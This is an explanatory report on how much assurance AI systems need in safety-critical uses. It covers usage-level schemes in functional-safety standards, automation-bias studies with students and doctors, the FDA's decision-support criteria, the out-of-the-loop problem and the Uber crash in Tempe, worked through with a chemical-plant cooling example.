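| A2 | In the safety system, where automatic decisions are not possible | A model looks for signs that the trip's thermometer is fouled and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model helps engineers choose the trip's threshold |
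| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model helps engineers design an alarm that prompts an operator to act |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model controls the cooling loop and so changes how often the trip must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model forecasts sales on an office computer with no link to the plant |

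Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. A decision tree with five branches might qualify. Class II covers technology for which existing standards are not enough but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety. Class III covers technology for which no such methods are known.

One system can contain components of different classes. The ordinary code that multiplies the numbers in a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

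| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing safety standards | Apply an appropriate set of requirements, based on existing standards and additional methods | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards |

A footnote also restricts the design by allowing the AI to learn only during development at levels A1 to C. At level D it may also learn in service, because changes in its behaviour cannot affect the safety function.

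For class II, the report divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it, and producing outputs. At each stage the developer selects the properties the system needs, finds ways to achieve them and sets criteria for accepting the result. For a model in the plant's trip, the data might need to include every known cause of overheating. The developer might then require a minimum number of simulated events for each cause.

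The table gives the same general recommendation for a class II model in the trip as for one that only affects how often the trip acts. The developer has to derive any difference in requirements from the existing standards, mainly from the SIL. The technology class therefore determines most of the result. The definition of class III nearly implies its recommendation, since the class consists of technology for which nobody knows suitable methods. The class partly reflects how hard the technology is to assure, so it can change as research progresses.

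### Why usage level is not authority

Usage levels can look like a scale of authority because A1 is the most demanding and D the least. But at four of the five roles in the plant, the forecasting model can have the same usage level. If it is only displayed, recommends a setpoint, moves the target within limits or controls the loop fully, it remains outside the trip but can affect how often the trip has to act. That puts it at level C, even though its authority ranges from advisory to autonomous. (A display that could not influence the operator's handling of the loop would be level D, but then it would serve little purpose.)

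A model that helps engineers choose the trip's threshold has no authority over the running plant, but it is at level B1 because the "1" describes the authority of the trip, and the trip acts automatically. The report treats the level of automation and control as a separate factor in classifying a use, alongside others such as transparency and the complexity of the environment.

Level C can be misleading for a model that fully controls the loop. The report says the level includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. This fits a model that only detects pump faults early. A model that controlled the loop and lost control once a month would be critical to the plant's risk, even though it would still be outside the safety function.

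### From a report to requirements

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the planned successor to the original technical report. As a technical specification, it can set requirements that an assessor checks, whereas a technical report provides information. It has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the project for the requirements, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples, a stage before publication, closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the scope is unchanged from the original report.

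For class II systems, the draft scope of the next IEC 61508 probably relies on the specification. If the specification is delayed, developers could have the new general standard without the additional requirements they need to apply it to class II.

Part 3 of the current edition of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software architecture techniques. The table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "NR" (positively not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. People sometimes quote this entry as a ban on AI, but a developer may still use the technique at those levels if they give their reasons and agree them with the assessor.

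The entry concerns only software that uses AI to forecast and correct faults while running, so it is not a general ban on AI. The standard's description of the technique refers to rules derived from specifications, which sounds more like the expert systems of the 1990s than a neural network. The entry also appeared in the first edition, before most current methods existed. It does not directly cover a trained model that decides when to shut down the reactor, because such a model does not correct faults.

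The developer would still have to meet Part 3's other requirements, including a detailed software specification, which a trained model usually lacks. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, some international standards explicitly forbid AI. The three classes in the draft scope of the new IEC 61508 suggest a move away from judging AI as a single technique, but the scope alone does not show whether the row will remain in Part 3.

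### The recommended setpoint and full loop control

A model that recommends a setpoint and one that operates the coolant valve are both at usage level C, so EASA's scheme is more useful for comparing them, although it does not govern chemical plants. Under that scheme, the model that recommends a setpoint is at level 1B. The model that operates the valve is at level 2B if the operator can intervene in every action. If the vessel can warm too fast for the operator to take over, it belongs at level 3, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

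The assurance level depends on how the assessor treats the trip. Losing control of the loop causes a shutdown if the trip works and a burst vessel if it does not. If the assessor counts only the shutdown, both roles might be level C. If they start from the burst and apply EASA's ban on reductions strictly, both would be level A and excluded. Under EASA's limit, how the assessor treats independent protection therefore matters more than any test of the model.

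Suppose both roles are level C and the operator can take over in time. Both need sound data, a stated design domain and a tested model. Full control needs more evidence on several points:

- **Behaviour under its own control.** Past records show what happened while the old controller worked the valve. When the vessel warmed, that controller increased the coolant flow, so high flow and high temperature often occur together in the data. A model that learned this pattern could forecast well under the old controller but conclude that reducing the flow would cool the vessel. The engineers would need trials in which the model's own actions affect its next inputs, first in a simulator and then on the plant.
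- **Every operating condition.** A recommendation can simply stop outside the design domain, leaving the old target in place. A controller has to keep the valve in a safe position through start-up, shutdown and pump failure.
- **Handover to the ordinary controller.** The engineers must show that a separate check detects unsuitable inputs or outputs and that the ordinary controller can take over at any moment, including while the temperature is changing quickly.
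- **Timing.** If the model adjusts the valve every second, the plant's computer must produce each output in time. A recommendation that arrives ten seconds late does little harm.
- **Intervention by the operator.** One recommendation an hour gives an operator 24 decisions a day to review. One valve adjustment a second gives 86,400, so the operator can only watch the overall behaviour. The engineers need evidence that the operator would notice a problem and take over before the trip acts.
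- **The rate of losing control.** Operating experience would take decades to confirm the rate that the safety calculation assumes. The company could instead assume more frequent losses of control and improve the trip to compensate.

Much of this evidence is unnecessary if the ordinary controller still operates the valve and the model can only adjust the controller's target within enforced limits. The engineers can then mostly analyse the controller and the limits instead of the model.

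## Advisory use: when people follow wrong advice

The usual argument is that a model that only advises needs less evidence than one that controls a valve, because an operator looks at each recommendation before acting on it, can compare it with other instruments, and can ignore it without changing anything in the plant. All of this holds for the chemical plant's recommended setpoint when the plant is running quietly. The coolant flow and the measured temperature are on the same screen, a new recommendation arrives once an hour, and a wrong target does little harm before somebody corrects it. Most grading schemes follow this argument and place advice in categories that require less evidence.

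The argument treats the operator as a safeguard, and like any other safeguard, the operator can be assessed by how often they fail when called on. Here, they are called on each time the system makes a wrong recommendation. Psychologists have measured these failures since the 1990s, and they call the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions automation bias.

### Students with a mostly reliable aid

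Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making*, compared people with and without a computer aid on a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

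Over 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed alert six times and recommended the wrong action another six times. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events without the alert on average, while students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong recommendations, although the correct reading was on the screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

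According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students did better. That is true of the silent events, but across all 100 events in the NASA report, aided students handled about 89 correctly and unaided students about 84, because the aid helped on the 88 events where it worked properly. On these figures, the aid would have stopped improving the total once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate is crude because people might rely less on a worse aid and because it counts every event as equally important. In a chemical plant, a model is most likely to go wrong in rare conditions, which are often the dangerous ones.

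In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added a second crew member, told some students that they must verify every recommendation, and displayed the word "Verify" beside recommendations. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the average number of wrong recommendations followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but made no difference to missed events.

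Skitka also gave students written scenarios in which a computer and gauges disagreed, for example about whether a reactor was overheating, and told them how reliable each source was. Given both sources, the students showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people who follow a wrong recommendation have usually stopped checking the gauges, rather than checked them and decided to believe the computer. The students did lean towards whichever source recommended doing something, so a false call for a shutdown may be more persuasive than a false all-clear.

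Professionals also follow wrong advice. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulator trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Doctors with a language model

Newer trials study medical diagnosis rather than tasks with buttons and gauges. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three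 of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those given the faulty set. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, wrong advice led to about 29 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases where it was given, or about 37 using the adjusted figures. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

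The trial found that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with an unreliable adviser do worse than doctors with none. Part of the difference may come from right advice helping the other group, rather than from wrong advice leading doctors to abandon diagnoses they would have reached on their own.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial that did include an unaided group. In it, 58 doctors trained to use language models worked through up to six cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent, while the time per case was about the same. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the aided doctors. People who check advice can therefore lose accuracy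 by rejecting good recommendations as well as by accepting bad ones.

The effect of a warning seems to depend on the information it gives. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The word "Verify" had not helped Skitka's students, perhaps because it was the same every time. A rating that changes from case to case shows a busy reader which recommendations to check, although it will mislead if all three models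 make the same mistake as the model giving the advice.

### Skill without the aid

The argument for a light grade also assumes that people could manage without the advice, but their ability to do so may change once they get used to it. Budzyń et al. (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen.

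Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent), as Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures. A standard calculation from these counts puts the true fall between about 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points, but it ignores differences between doctors, which would widen the range.

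The study was observational, so other changes over those months, such as in the mix of patients or the workload, could explain part of the fall. But after the AI arrived, the centres randomly chose which examinations would use it, so doctors could not have kept the easier patients for one group. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that he suspected over-reliance was part of the cause. The Decoder notes that the study covered only one AI system and highly experienced doctors, so the effect on trainees is unknown.

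This loss of skill does not by itself mean that the clinics should switch the system off. Numerous trials have found that AI increases detection while it is in use, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. As an invented example, if the system adds six points when it is on and the habit of using it takes away six points when it is off, a clinic that uses it for three-quarters of its examinations still gains three points on average. The loss matters most where the owner's safety argument depends on people working unaided when the system fails. If operators at the chemical plant have followed the model's setpoints for two years, the company should not assume that they would choose a target as well as they did before.

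### Counting the wrong actions

One measure of an adviser's influence is the rate of wrong actions it causes, which is the rate of wrong advice multiplied by the share of that advice people accept. If 2 per cent of the plant's setpoint recommendations are wrong and operators accept 40 per cent of those, 0.8 per cent of decisions are wrong because of the model. The 40 per cent figure is invented, but it is lower than the share that students followed in Skitka's study and close to the rough estimates from the doctors' trial.

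Whether 0.8 per cent is too high depends on how often operators would be wrong without advice. Suppose they would choose a wrong target in 1.5 per cent of decisions on their own. With advice, they follow a wrong recommendation in 0.8 per cent of decisions and wrongly override a good one in 0.3 per cent, a total of 1.1 per cent, so the advice is worth having. If they came to accept 80 per cent of wrong recommendations, the bad advice alone would cause errors in 1.6 per cent of decisions, and the plant would be better off without it, even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

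A fall in total mistakes can also hide a rise in mistakes on the decisions that matter. In 10,000 decisions, the unaided operators would make 150 mistakes and the aided ones 110. Suppose that a coolant pump is failing during 20 of those decisions and the model is wrong every time, because its training records contain hardly any pump failures. Operators who accept 40 per cent of the wrong advice make eight mistakes in those 20 decisions. If they would have made two on their own, the model has quadrupled mistakes during pump failures while cutting the total by more than a quarter.

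The company cannot work out the 40 per cent from its ordinary records. If operators accept 98 per cent of recommendations and 98 per cent are right, they may be checking every one perfectly or checking none. To find out, the company has to give operators some recommendations it knows are wrong, as the researchers did. The safe place to do this is a training simulator.

### Why checking fails

Checking takes time, and most checks find no error. If a proper check of one setpoint recommendation takes ten minutes, checking all 24 in a day takes four hours. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, operators would spend more than eight hours on checks for each error they found. Skipping most checks is a reasonable response, and instructing operators to verify everything does not reduce the time needed to find each error.

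Some checks are not independent of the model. If the coolant flow meter is stuck and the model uses the same meter, the flow reading will agree with a wrong forecast. A second chatbot is a similarly weak check if it learned from much the same text as the first. Most plants and hospitals cannot offer an independent source like the one in the flight simulator, which was perfect and always on display.

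Plausible errors are harder to spot than absurd ones. An operator would reject a recommended target of 300 °C at once, but 83 °C looks like an ordinary adjustment. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers cannot judge an answer by how well it is written. Omissions are even harder to spot because there is nothing to inspect. If a list of possible diagnoses leaves out the right one, a doctor has to think of it unprompted. People often fail to notice what an aid leaves out, and Skitka's students missed 41 per cent of the events that their automated aid did not flag.

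Like a shared trip model, a shared adviser can cause the same mistake at many sites at once. Suppose 50 plants receive the same wrong recommendation in one week. If the operators at each plant independently have a 40 per cent chance of accepting it, operators at about 20 plants will make the same mistake. The chance that operators at every plant reject it is less than one in ten billion.

### The FDA's test of independent review

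American medical regulation turns the idea of a person who can check into a legal test. Under a law of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so does not need to meet the rules for devices, if it satisfies four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets them:

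- the software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
- it works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct or replace their judgement;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

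The FDA cites automation bias as one reason for its reading of the last criterion. Software for an urgent, critical decision does not meet that criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside the device rules, but the same program remains a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

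Software can fail the criterion even when clinicians have time to review its advice. The guidance describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its use is not urgent, but it fails because the clinician does not learn exactly which inputs the software used, how the cases were spread across sites and patient groups, or which factors drove a particular recommendation. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if it names the guideline, shows how the patient's details match it and flags missing records.

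The current version of the FDA guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the earlier January text, notes a change from the 2022 guidance, which required software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking than a list, but adding options that no doctor would choose would not make doctors think more carefully.

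Cooley also objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004. The recent trials are better evidence that the bias exists, but they give less support for treating urgency as the main dividing line. The doctors in the faulty-advice trial had about 12 minutes per case, other references to consult and training in AI, and many still made mistakes. The FDA's criterion is whether the software makes an independent review possible, but a clinician who could review a recommendation may not do so. The guidance says that developers may need usability testing in some cases. Giving clinicians deliberately wrong recommendations in these tests, and counting how many they accept, would show how well their review catches errors.

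The criteria have no legal force in a chemical works, but they are useful for assessing the recommended setpoint. An hourly recommendation leaves time for review. The screen would have to show the readings behind the recommendation, say whether the training records covered similar conditions, and flag any missing sensor. The model would do worse on the first criterion, because the FDA treats a stream of repeated readings as a pattern, unlike a single test result. The distinction makes sense in the plant too, because an operator can judge one temperature by eye but not two hours of readings.

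### Document search at a nuclear plant

In November 2024 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant was introducing Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. Staff use it to search the plant's large store of technical documents. It has no part in operating the reactor, so its authority is advisory.

How much checking a search or summary tool needs depends on how the reader uses its output. If an engineer uses the tool to find a maintenance procedure and then works from the procedure itself, the procedure is an independent source, and a wrong search result wastes a few minutes. An engineer who reads only a summary is relying primarily on the software, in the FDA's sense, even if the summary links to the original.

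Missing documents are the harder problem. Suppose a search for reports on a pump's vibration returns three but misses a fourth, which records a cracked shaft. The engineer sees three genuine reports and nothing to show that one is missing. Older keyword searches also miss documents, for instance when a report uses another word for "vibration", so a plant can make a fair comparison by testing both kinds of search on questions with known answers. If a tool finds every relevant document in 300 representative searches, the plant can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than one search in 100.

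### Advice that ends up in a safety system

A search summary can also influence the design of safety equipment. Adelard says language models might be used in the nuclear industry to write safety cases, the documented arguments that a plant is safe. It is particularly concerned about models that write and test software, and expects off-the-shelf products to increasingly contain code written by them. A company could therefore have such code in its safety equipment without choosing to use AI.

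Adelard thinks it may be more feasible to verify a model's output in design and maintenance than during operation. Engineers have weeks to check a design, whereas an operator may have minutes. But design errors can take longer to show up. A trip threshold that is too high may stay hidden for years, until the trip is next needed, while a wrong temperature forecast shows up within ten minutes.

Suppose the engineers ask a language model to summarise a laboratory report on the reaction, and the summary gives the highest safe temperature but omits the condition that the feed must be pure. The engineers choose the threshold from the summary. A colleague who checks their arithmetic against the same summary will find nothing wrong, because the condition is missing there too.

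For design advice, the earlier calculation needs one more factor, the chance that a later review misses the error. If 2 per cent of the advice is wrong, engineers accept 40 per cent of that, and reviewers miss one accepted error in ten, then 0.08 per cent of the advised decisions carry an error into the finished system. With 100 such decisions in the design, the chance of at least one error is nearly 8 per cent. Most of these errors would be harmless, but if one in 20 stopped the trip from working at all, the chance of a trip that fails every demand would be about 0.4 per cent. The plant allows its trip a probability of failure on demand of 0.5 per cent, so design advice would use up about four-fifths of the allowance, not including failures of the thermometer or the valve.

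Engineers have the most influence over the reviewers' one-in-ten figure. A reviewer who works out the threshold from the laboratory data before seeing the proposed answer is much closer to an independent check. Testing the reaction in a small vessel is better still, because the result does not depend on anyone's reading of a document.

### When advice deserves the grade of an action

A protective function at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, may fail at most one demand in ten. An operator who accepts 40 per cent of wrong recommendations fails four in ten, and Skitka's students failed more than six. Grading advisory systems more lightly gives credit for a human check, but at these failure rates that check would not qualify even for SIL 1.

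A company can justify a lower grade for advice than for automatic action by showing that its operators catch wrong advice. If they reject all of 30 wrong recommendations, mixed in with sound ones during realistic simulator sessions, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that they accept fewer than one in ten wrong recommendations. The 30 have to include plausible errors and missing warnings, and arrive at the pace of real work. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to assume that people will follow the advice and to grade it as if the model acted on its own. Advice should carry the grade of the action, without any need for a test, if a rule obliges people to follow it, if they have no time or independent information to judge it, or if a mistake would stay hidden until a safety system had to work.

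Grading advice too heavily would also do harm if it kept useful tools out of use for years. The doctors who had a language model scored 27.5 points higher, after adjustment, than those without one. Often it is better to change how people use the advice so that the lighter grade is justified. The plant's operators could enter their own target before they see the model's recommendation, so that they have a judgement to compare it with. The controller's limits of 76 and 84 °C could also apply to targets that operators enter.

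With those changes, the hourly setpoint recommendation can keep a light grade. The same model might also advise operators whether to shut the reactor down during a pump failure. If they had three minutes to decide and there was no automatic trip, that advice would need the grade an automatic trip would have.

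## Supervisory use: whether a person can step in in time

The argument for supervisory authority is that the person watching can reverse the system's mistakes and so counts as a layer of protection.

Suppose the trained model in the chemical plant works the coolant valve and loses control of the temperature once a year. With only the trip as backup, the vessel would burst about once in 200 years. An operator who stopped nine out of ten losses of control would bring that rate back to the company's target of once in 2,000 years.

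To stop an incident, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, have enough time left to act, and still have the skill to run the loop by hand. If each of these four conditions were met nine times in ten, independently of the others, the operator would succeed only about two times in three. Stopping nine incidents in ten would require each condition to be met about 97 times in 100.

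### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of why it is difficult for a person to step in in time, concerns process plants much like this one. It argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then keeps the hardest work, such as handling abnormal conditions, but loses the routine work that used to provide practice for it.

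Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new temperature with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Someone who has watched an automatic loop for years may control it like a beginner, and usually has to take over when something is already wrong with the plant. If the temperature then oscillates, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or their own poor control is causing it.

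Operators' knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. In manually controlled plants, operators came in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act at once has no time to do this.

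Attention is another limit. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Good automatic control can also hide a fault. If the plant's coolant pump weakens, the controller opens the valve further and the temperature stays at 80 °C. An operator watching the temperature sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the vessel starts to warm, by which time most of the warning period has passed.

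Bainbridge's last objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no sound way to check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. This objection applies more strongly to trained models, because a conventional controller at least follows rules that an operator can learn. Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge, which is harder than monitoring a conventional controller.

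### Measurements of the out-of-the-loop problem

People who no longer take part in controlling a process lose track of it and are slower or worse at taking back control, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made it fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while the program was working greatly affected how much of their understanding they lost.

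Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means that results were always better with more automation, and −1 that they were always worse.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
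|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The losses were greatest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems before and after that step, the correlation between the degree of automation and manual performance after a failure was −0.90. However, the individual results suggest that only two of the six measured manual performance after a failure, so the figure is based on very little data.

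In the plant, the boundary falls between displaying a forecast and recommending a setpoint. Operators may therefore start to lose their readiness to take over while the model has only advisory authority. Keeping the model below the boundary may not prevent this, since the Polish doctors who found fewer growths when working without AI had been using a system that only pointed out possible growths.

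Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict human performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. That is a good reason not to apply the correlations to a real control room, but it does not show that trained operators do better. A company that relies on its operators still has to measure their performance, preferably in a realistic simulator of its own plant.

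Research on driving is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies that disagreed about whether drivers look away from the road more when supervising partial automation. Some of the disagreement may be explained by what drivers do with their free attention. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of such experiments, drivers who turn to other tasks are less aware of the situation than in manual driving. A highly automated car lets them do this, whereas cruise control that only keeps a distance from the car ahead still requires them to watch the road.

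Endsley later described an "automation conundrum", reported in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016). The more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This limits how much credit a company can claim for a reliable model and a watchful operator together. If the plant's loop loses control once in ten years and five teams share the shifts, each team would face a real loss of control about once in 50 years, so most operators would retire without seeing one.

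### Handing control to and from learning-based systems

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, analysed the handover itself as a hazard in nuclear reactors where a person shares control with an AI system or supervises one. The system might alert the operator too late. The operator might keep watching for warning signs that have already appeared, take over without knowing the state of the plant, or not complete the transfer. The paper cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American power station, where a transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual was not completed and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. No AI was involved, but an operator who needed several minutes to understand the situation would have been far too late.

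There is less direct evidence about people supervising trained controllers for months or years. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden Project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway, Bye (2026) asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has never done anything else will be able to. Bye gives no measurements, but argues that designers often leave the human role until last and should settle it at the start.

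He also suggests what he calls a "wild idea", in which a language model would give operators good and bad advice at random to keep them alert. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. Putting the bad advice in a training simulator can meet both concerns, because distrust there does no harm to the running plant.

People who supervise AI agents face the same difficulty at a faster pace. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog series, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which agents act and a person monitors them. The series argues by analogy rather than from a study, but arithmetic supports it. An agent that runs a command every five seconds runs 720 an hour, and a person who needs 30 seconds to check each one can check 120 of them, or one in six.

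### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and video.

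| Time | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds before | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will not cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 seconds before | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds before | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
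| 0.2 seconds before | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds before | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 seconds after | Disengaged | Brakes |

The software discarded an object's past positions every time it changed the classification, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. It also was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had occasionally met people doing so. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to recognise a real emergency.

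Uber's procedures told operators to supervise the car by watching the road, with their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving. Uber had a camera pointing at her but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars less than five months earlier, while General Motors' Cruise used two.

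The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, so it was predictable that an operator alone in the car would stop paying attention.

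An operator who relied on the software for a warning could not have taken control in time. The alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact. Nineteen minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the software alerted her that it was disengaging. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have given her less than half that time.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. In a later reconstruction on a closed course, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. When Uber resumed testing, it changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

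### A time budget for the plant

Whether supervision can work in the chemical plant depends partly on whether the operator has enough time to step in. The earlier example assumed an operator who takes over within five minutes of an alarm. Suppose that in simulator trials at the end of long, quiet shifts, operators without an alarm take longer: four minutes to notice that the model is overheating the vessel, five to find out why, and three to take over the valve and get the cooling to take effect.

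| Minutes | Temperature rises 2 °C a minute | Temperature rises 1 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| From 80 °C until the trip acts at 100 °C | 10 | 20 |
| To notice, diagnose and act | 12 | 12 |
| Left over | −2 | 8 |

If the temperature rises at 2 °C a minute, the trip acts before the typical operator does. Some operators would be faster, but the company should give supervision no credit in its safety calculation and treat the model's authority as autonomous. If engineers cap the rise at 1 °C a minute, the operator has eight minutes to spare and the company can give supervision credit.

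The credit given to supervision depends on slow responses as well as typical ones. If the median operator takes 12 minutes and one in ten takes longer than 20, supervision stops nine incidents in ten, which is just enough for a model that loses control once a year. The company would need to test many operators on several kinds of fault, because an average time is a poor guide to the slowest tenth.

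The cap also has to apply at every temperature up to 100 °C, because heat speeds up the reaction and a rise that starts slowly can accelerate. If the temperature starts rising at 1 °C a minute and the rate doubles with every 10 °C, the vessel reaches the trip threshold in about 11 minutes, and the operator is again too late.

### Limits, alarms, fallbacks and practice

A rate limit therefore has to act on the temperature itself. Ordinary code outside the model can open the coolant valve further whenever the measured rise exceeds 1 °C a minute, provided the cooling system has spare capacity. If the target were raised from 76 to 84 °C, the vessel would then take at least eight minutes to reach it, which is a small drawback. If the coolant pump fails, however, the vessel may warm faster than 1 °C a minute however far the valve opens.

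Limiting the model's choices can remove the need for a person to step in. If the ordinary controller operates the valve and the model can only set targets between 76 and 84 °C, a wrong target cannot by itself take the vessel to 100 °C. A model that operates the valve directly needs a different limit, such as a minimum valve opening. This minimum has to vary with the operating mode, because too much cooling during start-up can let unreacted feed build up.

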